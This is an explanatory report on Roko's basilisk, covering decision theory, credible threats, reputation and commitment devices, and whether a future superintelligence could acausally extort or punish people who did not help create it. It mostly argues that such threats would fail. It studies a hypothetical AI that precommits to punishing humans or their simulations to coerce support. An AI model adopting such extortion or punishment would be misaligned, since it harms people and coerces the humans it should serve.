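# Why a future AI would have little reason to carry out threats, and how agents that model each other can commit to threats or rewards

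## The 2010 argument about a punishing AI, and the terms needed to judge it

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. The user Roko posted the argument on 23 July 2010 on LessWrong, a community forum whose members often wrote about the risks of advanced AI and about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Other users later named it after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because the punishment would supposedly fall only on people who had come across the idea.

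The usual reply is that once the AI exists, punishing people for what they did earlier uses up resources and gains it nothing. That is a good reply, but it depends on a particular view of rational choice that philosophers have argued over since 1969.

### Roko's post

The AI in Roko's post is benevolent. It is a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, and its goal is humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if their moral thinking had room to mature. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, had proposed this as a goal for a safe AI.

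Such an AI would prevent an enormous amount of death and suffering, so each day of delay is a loss by its own values. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, which is scornful of the argument but quotes the deleted post at length, gives a figure of more than 150,000 deaths a day. Whether and when the AI arrives depends partly on people who live before it, who can give money to reduce "existential risks", the dangers that might destroy humanity first. Some of these people think hard about what a superintelligence would do. If they can foresee that it will punish anyone who understood the stakes and held back, some of them will give more, and the AI will come sooner. So an AI that takes this influence into account seems to have a reason to be the kind that punishes. In Roko's words, which LessWrong quotes on its page about the affair, it "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors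 who knew about existential risks" and gave less than their whole disposable income.

Oddly, the threat would fall on people already trying to help and spare those who never thought about the AI, because it cannot influence them. Roko suggested that the least generous half of existing donors might suffer. Thinking about the threat increases a person's risk, because the AI's policy can influence only people who work out what it is. Dying before the AI exists would not be an escape, since the AI might punish a simulation of the person instead.

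Roko meant all this as an objection to building such an AI, although some retellings wrongly say he was urging readers to donate. Rob Bensinger, in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* (2015), recounts an exchange under the original post. Another user remarked that threats of torture would bring the developers a mob with pitchforks instead of donations. Roko agreed, wrote "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks", and asked for a different goal that would not let the AI punish people who were reducing the risk. He reasoned that an AI with the proposed goal would intolerably punish its own supporters, so nobody should build one.

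Yudkowsky replied to the post in capital letters, deleted it within hours together with its comments, and banned the subject for about five years. In his deletion notice, he said that the post had caused some readers real distress. He later explained on Reddit that he had thought Roko's version of the argument obviously wrong, but had feared that somebody might repair it and saw no benefit to anyone in leaving it up. He also called his outburst foolish. Many outsiders concluded that the forum's members believed the argument. Bensinger, however, reports that commenters promptly rejected it, and LessWrong quotes the user Gwern as saying that only a few members took it very seriously. These reports are weak evidence, since the ban kept people from saying what they thought. A 2016 poll of the forum's wider readership is better evidence. Of 1,469 respondents, 72% called the argument incorrect,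 23% called it correct but thought that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 5% accepted it outright. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a later forum post that argues the other side, concedes an apparent consensus on the forum that such extortion does not work on human beings.

### Alice and Bob

Roko's post combines a claim about threats with claims about charity, simulation and human values. LessWrong isolates the claim about threats with a case of two agents who live at different times. Alice lives first. She is certain that Bob will exist later, and she has his exact source code. The code makes Bob do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. Alice reads the code and, it seems, leaves the money, so Bob gets her to pay before he exists.

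This case illustrates most of the terms needed to judge Roko's argument. Bob's rule is a *policy*, a complete plan for what an agent does in each situation it might face. Bob faces only two situations, money and no money. Half of his policy is a *threat*, a declared or predictable policy of harming someone unless they comply, where carrying out the harm also leaves the agent worse off. Bob is the *threatener* and Alice is the *target*. Threats are puzzling because Bob would lose by hurting Alice, which gives her a reason to doubt that he would do it. The other half is a *promise*, a declared or predictable policy of benefiting someone if they comply, where providing the benefit leaves the giver worse off.

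A threat or promise is *credible* when the other party has good reason to expect the agent to carry it out. A person can be terrified of an empty threat, so fear doesn't show that a threat is credible. A *commitment* is anything that fixes now what an agent will do later, even if the agent would then prefer to do something else. A binding contract can be a commitment, and so can a program that nobody can alter. Bob's hold over Alice is *acausal*, meaning that it works through prediction or similarity of reasoning, with no physical influence from one party's choice to the other's. Alice works out what Bob will do and acts on that, although he sends her nothing.

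Now suppose that Alice leaves no money. Bob comes into existence, finds nothing, and would have to use some of his resources to harm her. Whether he does depends on how he makes decisions, and the three main theories disagree here. Philosophers usually compare them on an older puzzle that involves no threats.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already guessed your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed you would take that box alone. The predictor has left, and nothing you do now can change what is in the boxes. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of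 the time.

| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Causal decision theory* is the rule of choosing the act with the best causal effects, treating the past as fixed. Let q be the chance that the opaque box is already full. Taking only that box is worth q × $1,000,000 on average. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

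*Evidential decision theory* is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news to learn you had done. Here each act is evidence about what the predictor guessed, so the chance of a full box depends on which act you choose. If you take one box, the chance is 99%, and the average payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you take both, the chance is 1%, and the average payoff is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box. With these amounts, taking one box has the higher average payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

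People who take one box tend to leave richer. Defenders of causal decision theory do not deny this, but they reply that the problem rewards irrationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. They can even grant that a rational person who saw the problem coming should cultivate a disposition to take one box, while holding that the act of taking one box is irrational. Threats raise the same difficulty, because Bob may benefit from being an agent who would punish even if carrying out the punishment would not benefit him.

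Philosophers have not settled the matter. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 31% of the 1,071 philosophers who gave a view favoured one box and 39% favoured two. Among the 48 specialists in decision theory, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured two. The usual reply to Roko therefore rests on the majority view among specialists.

Roko's argument relied on a third approach, the family of *logical decision theories*. An agent following one of these theories chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky proposed the first, timeless decision theory, and the cryptographer Wei Dai followed with updateless decision theory; functional decision theory came later. The Alignment Forum's *Newcomb's Problem* summarizes the shared principle: "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm."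 Yudkowsky and Soares explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both display 7336. It would make no sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other stayed the same. A good predictor's model of you is like the second calculator. An agent who reasons this way therefore considers only two possibilities, taking one box that is probably full or taking two boxes, one of which is probably empty, and takes one box.

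That is also the evidential theorist's choice, so the two approaches can look the same. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish them with another standard case, the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, also gives them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Under plain evidential decision theory, you should abstain, because wanting to smoke and doing so would be evidence that you have the lesion. Under causal decision theory, you should smoke, because abstaining cannot remove a lesion. You should also smoke under functional decision theory, because the lesion neither contains a model of your reasoning nor responds to one, so your decision does not determine whether you have it. A logical decision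 theorist therefore acts on a correlation between two things only if one of them runs the other's reasoning or represents it accurately.

### What this means for Bob

In Alice and Bob's case, Alice has the predictor's role and Bob makes the choice. If Bob follows causal decision theory, he leaves Alice alone, because harming her would not change whether she has paid and would make him worse off. Alice can see this in his code, so his threat isn't credible and she keeps her money. If Bob instead follows evidential decision theory and has already looked for the money, his threat still fails, because punishing Alice would give him no new evidence about whether she paid.

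If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he may reason differently. Alice had his decision procedure in front of her and worked through it accurately before she decided, so she got the same answer he does about how he would respond if she didn't pay. Bob can therefore regard "punish if unpaid" as an output that brought about payment, in the same sense that leaving the $1,000 behind "brings about" a full box. Roko's idea was that a way of reasoning its inventors valued for making cooperation possible between distant agents might also make extortion possible between them.

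Bob's situation resembles Newcomb's problem but differs in two important ways. Someone who takes one box gives up $1,000 even when everything goes well, whereas Bob loses something only if his threat fails and he has to use resources on a punishment that has visibly not worked. The predictor in Newcomb's problem also fills the boxes by a fixed rule, while Alice has her own interests and might adopt a policy of refusing all such demands. If she did, Bob would gain nothing by including a punishment in his procedure.

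Roko's argument works only if the AI, once it existed, would carry out the punishment, and if people living before it could have good reason to expect that. We can judge the first condition without the second if the AI follows causal decision theory, but not if it follows a logical decision theory, because then punishing would have a point only if somebody had already predicted it accurately. Alice could predict Bob accurately because she had his code, but the donors in Roko's post could only guess about a machine that nobody had designed.

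## Why punishment gains an AI nothing once its goal is achieved

Bob's threat failed under causal decision theory because harming Alice could not bring him the money. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on other people's choices, worked out the same point decades before Roko's post, in work on strikes and nuclear war. Their version is more exact and shows what would have to change for the threat to work.

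### A game with two moves

Suppose a threatener demands something and announces that it will punish refusal. The target then complies or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener chooses whether to punish. The numbers below are invented, and measure how good each outcome is for each side compared with an unpunished refusal.

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Target complies | 100 | −30 |
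| Target refuses, threatener punishes | −20 | −200 |
| Target refuses, threatener does nothing | 0 | 0 |

*Backward induction* means solving a game by working out the last move first and then working back to the start. Here the threatener moves last, and only if the target refuses. It would then get −20 by punishing or 0 by doing nothing, so it does nothing. The target can predict this, so it refuses, which gives it 0 instead of the −30 it would get by complying.

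By the time the threatener decides whether to punish, it has already missed the 100 it hoped for, so that gain doesn't affect its decision. The severity of the punishment doesn't affect it either. Even if being punished were worth −2,000,000 to the target, the threatener would still prefer 0 to −20, and a target who knew this would still refuse. Severity matters only to a target who is unsure what the threatener will do. With the numbers in the table, the target does better on average by complying if the chance of punishment is above 15%, and a worse punishment lowers that threshold.

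### The AI that already exists

Unlike this threatener, Roko's AI can punish only if somebody builds it. If enough people refuse to help, it will never exist to carry out the threat. So it only has to decide whether to punish if it has succeeded without the target's help.

Suppose achieving its goal is worth 100 to the AI, and punishing the people who refused its demand would reduce that to 80. If their refusal also delayed the AI, and the delay lost it 40, it would end up with 40 if it punished them and 60 if it left them alone. Punishment subtracts the same 20 however much the refusal hurt the AI. An ordinary blackmailer can hope that a stubborn victim will still pay, but the AI's demand was about what people did before it existed, so nobody can comply any more.

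In a 2014 Reddit comment reproduced on LessWrong, Yudkowsky wrote that the most obvious obstacle to the basilisk is that the AI, once it existed, would have "no incentive" to carry out its threat. In terms of causal decision theory, he explained, a future punishment cannot physically cause better outcomes in the past. He added that an AI able to influence people through their expectations would much rather have them believe the threat than spend resources carrying it out. Whether they believed it is already settled by the time the AI exists.

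### Empty threats

Backward induction gives one answer to the two-move game, but Nash equilibrium, a more permissive standard, gives two. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. In one equilibrium, the target refuses and the threatener does not punish. In the other, the threatener plans to punish any refusal and the target complies, because −30 from complying is better than −200 from being punished. The threatener then collects its 100, and the plan to punish does not reduce its payoff because it never has to carry it out.

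In that equilibrium the threat works, although the threatener would not want to carry it out. Reinhard Selten, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with Nash and John Harsanyi, found a way to exclude such cases. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a seminar held for the prize, Harsanyi recounts that Selten had realized strategies could fully satisfy Nash's definition and still be partly irrational.

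His remedy was *subgame perfection*. A subgame is the rest of a game from a point at which the players know everything that has happened so far. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies also form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those they never expect to reach. In the two-move game, a refusal leaves the threatener to choose between −20 for punishing and 0 for not punishing, so the plan to punish is not an equilibrium of that subgame. Only the equilibrium with refusal is subgame perfect. In his *Award ceremony speech*, Mäler called the threats that Selten had excluded "empty", because carrying them out would not be in the player's interest if the occasion arose.

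Selten later proposed a stricter standard, trembling-hand perfection, under which strategies must still make sense if players occasionally make mistakes. Suppose the target means to comply but accidentally refuses one time in a hundred. A threatener that punishes these refusals now receives 0.2 less on average than one that ignores them.

Both standards describe what ideally rational players would do. They are not evidence that a given person or machine will act that way, and a threatener that doesn't could benefit considerably as a result.

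### Why threats need commitment

Nash had analysed threats in a setting where this difficulty does not arise. Harsanyi credited him with distinguishing cooperative games, in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, from non-cooperative games, in which they can do neither. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) considers two people whose interests partly conflict and who can reach a binding deal. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) summarizes Nash's model as a two-stage game. Each player first chooses a threat, and the two threats determine what both will get if they fail to agree. The players then agree on the division that maximizes the product of their gains over that fallback.

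Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $100 in this model. If each gets nothing when talks fail, they split it equally. Now suppose Ann threatens to do something if talks fail that would cost her $20 and Ben $60, while Ben has no threat. If Ann's share is x, agreeing leaves her x + 20 better off than if talks fail, and leaves Ben (100 − x) + 60 better off. The product of these gains is largest when they are equal, at x = 70. Ann's threat therefore earns her an extra $20 without her ever carrying it out.

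She gets the extra money only if something would compel her to carry out the threat. If talks broke down, she would rather keep her $20. If she were free to do so, each of them would again get zero without a deal, and the split would return to $50 each. Nash's result therefore gives the value of a threat to someone who is already bound to carry it out. Abreu and Pearce argue in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that this difficulty is much smaller when the players keep dealing with each other, but Roko's AI and its targets meet at most once.

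In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked how a threatener could become bound to carry out a threat. He first set aside threats that merely inform. A country that says it will fight if attacked, for example, may only be describing what it would want to do anyway. He was more interested in threats of acts that, he wrote, the threatener has no reason to perform "either before the event or after", such as massive retaliation for a small encroachment or a costly strike over a few cents an hour.

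The threatener does have an incentive to bind itself in advance, because the threat is what achieves its aim, and it never has to carry out a threat that succeeds. In the two-move game, it would need to ensure, before the target chose, that it would lose more than 20 by backing down, and it would need to let the target know. Punishing would then be its better option after a refusal. The target would see this and comply, and the threatener would get its 100 without punishing anyone.

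Schelling compared this to the "last clear chance", a legal doctrine about accidents. One of two people heading for a collision may lose the power to prevent it before the other does. If one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other realizes it, the other has to give way. A commitment works by leaving the target with the last chance to avoid harm. For Roko's AI the order is reversed, because the donors choose years before it exists and it can relent until the very end. To threaten them effectively, it would have to be bound before they chose, but it could not bind itself before it existed.

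Schelling also considered what happens when a threat fails. Before the threatener carries it out, there is a period in which both sides would like to undo the commitment. He observed that the threat no longer has any value as a deterrent, and the commitment is the only remaining motive for carrying it out. Once an AI exists, it is permanently in this position toward the people who did not help, so it has no motive to punish them unless it has committed to doing so.

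An AI's intelligence does little to make its threat credible. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot, because the householder can't count on him to notice that stabbing himself would be pointless. Roko's AI is supposed to be extremely good at working out what serves its goals. The more firmly people believe that, the less reason they have to expect it to spend resources on a punishment that serves none of those goals, at least if an action can serve a goal only by helping to cause it.

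### Threats with nothing behind them

*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) examines whether a threatener can extract money by repeating its demand when it cannot commit to punishing a refusal or to holding back after a payment. The threatener can carry out its threat only once. Shavell and Spier found that it cannot extract any money if carrying out the threat would leave it any worse off.

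The reason is easiest to follow in *Schelling on bargaining* (2005), a set of University of Helsinki lecture slides with a similar model. In each period the victim decides how much to pay. The threatener then either carries out the threat, which ends the game, or waits for the next period. Suppose that carrying out the threat is worth −20 to the threatener. The victim has a reason to pay only if the threatener would carry it out after some refusal. But doing so gives the threatener −20 and ends any chance of further payment, while waiting forever gives 0. The threatener therefore waits after every refusal, and the victim never pays. This holds even if the game has no end, so a threatener who cannot commit gains nothing by being patient.

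The result changes if the threatener would profit from carrying out the threat, for example if a blackmailer could sell embarrassing photographs to a newspaper for 20. If the number of periods is fixed, the blackmailer will sell in the last one whatever the victim has paid, so the victim pays nothing then. The blackmailer therefore gains nothing by waiting in the period before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the blackmailer sells at once and the victim never pays. If there is no fixed last period, steady payments become possible, because the prospect of the next payment can keep the blackmailer from selling. If each side values a payment in the next period at 90% of a payment now, 2 per period is worth as much to the blackmailer as an immediate sale for 20. A victim who would lose 200 from publication would be willing to pay up to 20 per period.

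In this report's terms, the blackmailer is not making a threat, since it would lose nothing by publishing. The case still shows that a taste for cruelty would not make an AI's threats effective. An AI that simply enjoyed hurting people would hurt them whether or not they had helped it, so nobody would have a reason to help. For its threats to work, it would have to enjoy hurting only those who had refused.

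### What the argument assumes

The claim that an existing AI would not punish anyone for failing to help rests on five premises.

1. Punishing costs the AI something.
2. Nobody whose later behaviour matters to the AI will find out whether it punished. An extortionist with many victims is in a different position: the forum post *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* gives the example of twenty targets, where making an example of one who resists keeps the other nineteen in line.
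3. The AI does not value punishing refusers for its own sake.
4. Nothing bound the AI to punish before the targets made their choices.
5. The AI judges its acts only by what they cause.

If others are watching the AI, or if it wants revenge, punishing may be worth more to it than −20. If something committed it to punishing beforehand, it may have no choice. Backward induction is still sound in both cases, provided the payoffs and available moves are specified correctly.

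The fifth premise is different because it concerns how the AI reasons. An agent could accept every number in the table and still punish, because it thinks it should judge its whole policy instead of the single act that remains after a refusal. Such an agent rejects the first step of backward induction. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in the same 2014 comment, where he drew a comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Many people doubt that rational agents must always betray each other when they play this game once. Yudkowsky wrote that most of the theories supporting that doubt, including his own, also give reason to doubt the "no incentive" reply to the basilisk. He did not rely on that reply alone, and thought the basilisk faced other obstacles,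 chiefly how little anyone knows about the AI in question.

The standard reply does not fully answer Roko's argument, because he had already denied the fourth and fifth premises. He wrote that the AI "may have precommitted" to punishing, and he had in mind an AI that reasoned acausally. The reply succeeds against someone who thinks an AI would punish people merely because it wished they had helped. Against Roko, it shifts the argument to whether an AI could be committed, and would reason, in the way he supposed.

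### If punishing costs almost nothing

The first premise also looks weak because a superintelligence might control the resources of a whole planet or more, and punishing one person, or a simulation of one, would use a tiny fraction of them. It seems odd to rest so much on such a small use of resources.

Backward induction gives the same answer however small the AI's loss from punishing is. If punishing is worth −0.001 instead of −20, the AI still does better by doing nothing. The answer would change only if the loss were exactly zero. The AI would then be indifferent after a refusal, and the equilibrium in which the target complies out of fear would be subgame perfect. But an AI with any other use for its resources always loses at least a little by punishing.

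But if punishing lowers the AI's utility only slightly, the conclusion holds only if the other premises are almost exactly true. If punishing lowers its utility by 20, the AI needs a reason worth more than 20 to do it. If the loss is only 0.001, a slight wish to see refusers suffer would be enough, as would a slim chance that somebody the AI wants to impress is watching.

*Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) presents a quantitative model of human anger. One player can share $20 or grab most of it. If she grabs, the other player can accept what is left or punish her by leaving both of them with nothing. If both cared only about money, she would grab and he would accept. In the model, however, he becomes frustrated when he gets less than he expected, and he then wants to reduce her winnings. How strongly he wants this depends on θ, which measures how much venting his frustration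 matters to him.

Suppose he expected $13 and her grab leaves him $3. His frustration is 10, and punishing her would cost him $3 and take $17 from her. He punishes her if θ is above 3 ÷ (10 × 17), or about 0.018. If he had expected $18 and the grab left him $8, punishing her would cost him $8 and take $12 from her. θ would then have to be above 8 ÷ (10 × 12), or about 0.067. He needs nearly four times as much anger in the second case, mainly because punishing her costs him more. The same arithmetic applies to any motive that grows with the harm done to the person who refused, though nothing in this suggests that an AI would get angry.

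Weak motives can also count against punishing, and the AI that Roko described has a strong motive not to punish. It is benevolent, so the suffering of the person it punishes is a loss by its own values, however little computing power the punishment takes. If it gave the target's interests only a tenth of the weight of its own, the target's −200 would lower its payoff by another 20. The objection that punishment takes too few resources to deter an AI therefore has little force in Roko's original scenario. It has much more force if the AI does not care about people at all, since the resources would then be negligible and a very faint reason to punish could outweigh them.

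## How reputation, revenge or a binding device can make punishment pay

People often punish others, even at a loss to themselves, because somebody else is watching. A chain of shops that slashes its prices to ruin a newcomer may lose money in that town but profit overall if possible competitors in other towns hear about it and stay out. Game theorists had trouble explaining this because backward induction appears to rule it out.

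### The chain-store paradox

Reinhard Selten posed the problem in 1978. A monopolist has a branch in each of several towns and faces one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter, and each sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor enters, the monopolist can share the market peacefully or start a price war. The payoffs below fit the version in Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982).

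| Outcome in one town | Competitor | Monopolist |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, monopolist shares | 0.5 | 0 |
| Competitor enters, monopolist fights | −0.5 | −1 |

With a single town, this works like the two-move game. Fighting costs the monopolist 1, so it shares the market, and the competitor enters. With twenty towns, the same thing happens in every town, even though a price war in the first looks like a way to deter later competitors. In the last town there are no later competitors to deter, so the monopolist shares regardless of what it did before, and the last competitor enters. A fight in the second-last town therefore can't change what happens in the last one, so the monopolist shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

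Selten himself found this hard to believe, and thought it more natural for the monopolist to fight early and relent only near the end. In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out that the conclusion is odd because it implies that a competitor who had watched the monopolist fight every previous newcomer would still confidently expect it to share.

### A one-in-a-thousand doubt

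Kreps and Wilson removed the paradox by making the competitors slightly unsure about the monopolist's payoffs. In their model, the monopolist has a small chance of being "strong", which means it does better by fighting than by sharing, perhaps because it enjoys being tough. Otherwise it is "weak" and has the payoffs in the table. The monopolist knows which type it is, but the competitors can only watch what it does.

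If the monopolist ever shares a market, it proves that it is weak, and every later competitor enters. So a weak monopolist has a reason to fight as a strong one would, because fighting loses it 1 in the current town but keeps later competitors out.

Even a very small doubt can deter entry. In equilibrium, a competitor stays out if the chance that the monopolist is strong is greater than 0.5ⁿ, where n is the number of towns left, including the competitor's own, and 0.5 is the competitor's payoff from entering without a fight. If the chance is 0.001, the competitor stays out with ten towns left, because 0.5¹⁰ is about 0.00098, but enters with nine left, because 0.5⁹ is about 0.00195.

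Competitors stay out while ten or more towns are left because a fight is too likely. With eleven or more left, even a weak monopolist would certainly fight. With ten left, a weak one would fight only about half the time, which makes the overall chance of a fight 51.2%. A competitor who enters can therefore expect a slight loss, 0.488 × 0.5 − 0.512 × 0.5 = −0.012. With nine left, the chance of a fight drops to 25.6%, and a competitor can expect to gain by entering.

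In a chain of 100 towns, the first 91 competitors would therefore stay out. A weak monopolist could expect to earn 182 without fighting any of them. If everyone knew it was weak, it would earn nothing.

Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result with a different kind of doubt. In their model, the monopolist loses by fighting, but its competitors see a tiny chance that it follows a fixed rule of always fighting. As this chance shrinks towards zero, fights become vanishingly rare, but fear of them still keeps competitors out. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that competitors may stay out even if each knows that the monopolist loses by fighting, as long as each isn't sure that the others know it too. The monopolist might then fight to impress the others.

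These models show that reputation can make punishment worthwhile, but their results depend heavily on what the competitors are unsure about. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing that uncertainty cleverly enough. The results also depend on having many rounds. With only one town, a competitor stays out only if the monopolist has more than a 50% chance of being strong, so a one-in-a-thousand chance has no effect.

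### Who would be watching the AI?

An AI that has succeeded and has no rivals is like the monopolist after the last town, because it has nobody left to deter. Milgrom and Roberts found that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it. This AI could never use a reputation for punishing people who did not help to build it, because nobody can help to build it any more.

If a future AI wanted living people to obey it, it would do better to punish those who disobeyed its orders than to punish people for what they did before it existed. From the second kind of punishment, others would learn little about what would happen if they disobeyed now. An AI that could easily stop people from disobeying would also have little need to frighten them.

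An AI that expects many encounters with other powerful agents, such as rival AIs, could benefit greatly from a reputation for carrying out threats. But punishing people who had failed to help it might not earn it that reputation. In Kreps and Wilson's model, fighting a competitor is evidence that a monopolist is strong, because a weak one loses by fighting. A superintelligence would lose almost nothing by punishing helpless people, so the punishment would be poor evidence that it would accept heavy losses in a conflict with an equal. If it were benevolent, it might also prefer to be known for keeping its promises.

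Reputation is also a less reliable advantage against opponents who have their own reputations to protect. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, a monopolist and a single competitor meet repeatedly, each unsure whether the other is strong. Both may fight at a loss, each hoping the other will give in first, even if both are almost certainly weak. An AI that punished people to look tough might likewise face rivals who fought back for the same reason.

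*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a forum post about how several powerful AI systems might bind themselves, adds that reputations may fail when they matter most. If the stakes rise over time, an agent loses little by behaving reliably while they are low, whatever it plans to do later. Once one side can wipe out the other, there may also be few future dealings left to protect. Kreps and Wilson's model has the same weakness. With the payoffs above, a weak monopolist gives in to the first newcomer if it values each town less than a third as much as the one before.

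A reader of the post replied that this problem partly corrects itself, because if good behaviour at low stakes is weak evidence, fewer agents will bother to fake it, and it becomes better evidence again. Even so, wanting to impress its rivals would give an AI a reason to punish past refusers only if the rivals could see the punishment and would draw the right conclusion from it.

### Revenge as a commitment

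A person who wants revenge has a reason to punish even when no one else will find out. The economist Robert Frank argued in his book *Passions Within Reason* that emotions can commit people to acts they would reject if they calculated coolly. *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason* (Collins 2012) summarizes his argument that guilt can stop a person from cheating when cheating would benefit them, and that anger can make a person punish a cheat however much it harms them. According to Prospect's *Virtue is a grace*, Frank opened with the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys, two American families. Some Hatfields massacred some McCoys in revenge, and then suffered revenge themselves. The killing was self-defeating, but a family known for avenging its dead whatever the consequences may be less likely to be attacked in the first place.

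Another economist, Jack Hirshleifer, put the same idea into the title of an essay, *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, compares such emotions to a doomsday machine, because they take the decision away from the part of the mind that weighs the consequences. His example is Britain's war with Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982. Most Britons were proud to have fought, although the islands had almost no economic or strategic value. Frank had pointed out that for the same money Britain could have given every islander a Scottish castle and a lifetime pension.

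Revenge may also explain why people believe threats of nuclear retaliation. Firing back after a devastating first strike would not bring anybody back to life, but *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’* (2017) argues that the threat is credible because everyone recognizes how strongly people want to hit back. On this account, evolution favoured revenge because it deters attackers, but people take revenge because they expect to enjoy it, not because they are thinking about deterrence. The article applies the same reasoning to the small groups of military advisers that some states station in an ally's territory. They could not stop an invasion, but their deaths would make people at home angry enough to fight.

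Some experimental evidence suggests that anger makes threats more believable. In *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, Reed and DeScioli (2017) describe an online game in which one player proposed how to split a dollar and the other could accept the offer or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Before making an offer, the proposer received a written demand and a short video of the other player, who was really an actress. Proposers offered more when she looked angry than when her face was neutral if she demanded 70%, but her expression made no difference if she demanded 50%, presumably because a demand for an equal split was already believable.

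That experiment tested whether people believed the threat, while Dufwenberg and colleagues also tested whether people carried threats out. In their experiment, some players could send a message before their partner decided whether to share money or grab most of it. Threats made partners less likely to grab, but also led to more costly punishment.

Their model of anger suggests how making a threat could help make it credible. A player who makes a threat and thinks his partner believed it expects her to share. If she grabs the money anyway, he is more disappointed than if he had said nothing. That can make him angry enough to carry out a punishment he would otherwise have thought too expensive.

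This mechanism does not easily apply to Roko's AI. An AI created after people have refused to help never expected their help, so their refusal cannot frustrate it in this way. It would have to hold a grudge about something that happened before it had any expectations.

An AI might get a taste for revenge from training that rewarded retaliation against rivals, from learning to imitate vengeful people, or from builders who gave it one deliberately. Intelligence alone would not produce it. Humans probably have this taste because it protected their ancestors, who lived among people who could remember how they had responded to an attack. For Roko's argument to work, the AI's desire for revenge would also have to be directed only at people who had knowingly held back, and be strong enough to outweigh its benevolence.

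People would also have to know about this wish before they decided whether to help. Pinker suggests, though he admits it is unproven, that facial expressions evolved partly to advertise emotions, and that they are convincing because they are tied to bodily reactions that people can't easily fake. A machine that nobody has built can't show anyone that it is angry. If it turned out to be vengeful for reasons nobody had foreseen, it could hurt people, but it would not have given them any reason to help.

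### Doomsday machines and letters of last resort

A threatener with no audience and no desire for revenge can still take away its own later choice. Pinker describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a car. The buyer makes a public, enforceable bet of $5,000 with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. Paying even a dollar more would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would walk away. A dealer who can make a profit at $16,000 has to accept. Similarly, a hijacker is harder to overpower if he wears explosives that will go off at the slightest jolt.

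A famous fictional device of this kind appears in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviet Union has buried bombs that will destroy all human and animal life if anyone attacks the country or tries to disarm them. The bombs would be a strong deterrent if other countries knew about them, but the Soviet leader is keeping them secret until he can announce them the following Monday. An American officer orders an attack before then.

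*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that the real Soviet Union also seems to have built a system that sensors could trigger with minimal human involvement, and that it told outsiders little about it. Automatic devices are simple enough that an enemy can understand what they will do, but they can also respond to the wrong thing. According to the post, unforeseen details such as unusual weather have nearly caused mistaken launches of nuclear weapons.

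*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) discusses Britain's "letters of last resort", secret letters that each new prime minister writes to the commanders of the country's submarines. The letters contain instructions for what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government, which may include retaliating. By the time a commander opens the letter, retaliation can't save the government. But if commanders always obey, the prime minister's decision takes effect even though the prime minister can no longer reconsider it.

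Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate the logic with a two-move game. One player can hand over a coin or keep it, and the other can then start a nuclear war that destroys them both. To get the coin, the second player must first bind himself to start the war if the first player keeps it.

The real letters are a less perfect commitment because they are secret. An enemy has to guess what they say and whether the commanders would obey. That may be enough, since even a small chance of a nuclear strike can deter an attack. A prime minister could even secretly order the commanders not to retaliate and still benefit from the enemy's uncertainty. This bluff would fail if the enemy could read the letters. An order to retaliate would then be a stronger deterrent, unless the enemy had already committed to attacking any country that gave such an order.

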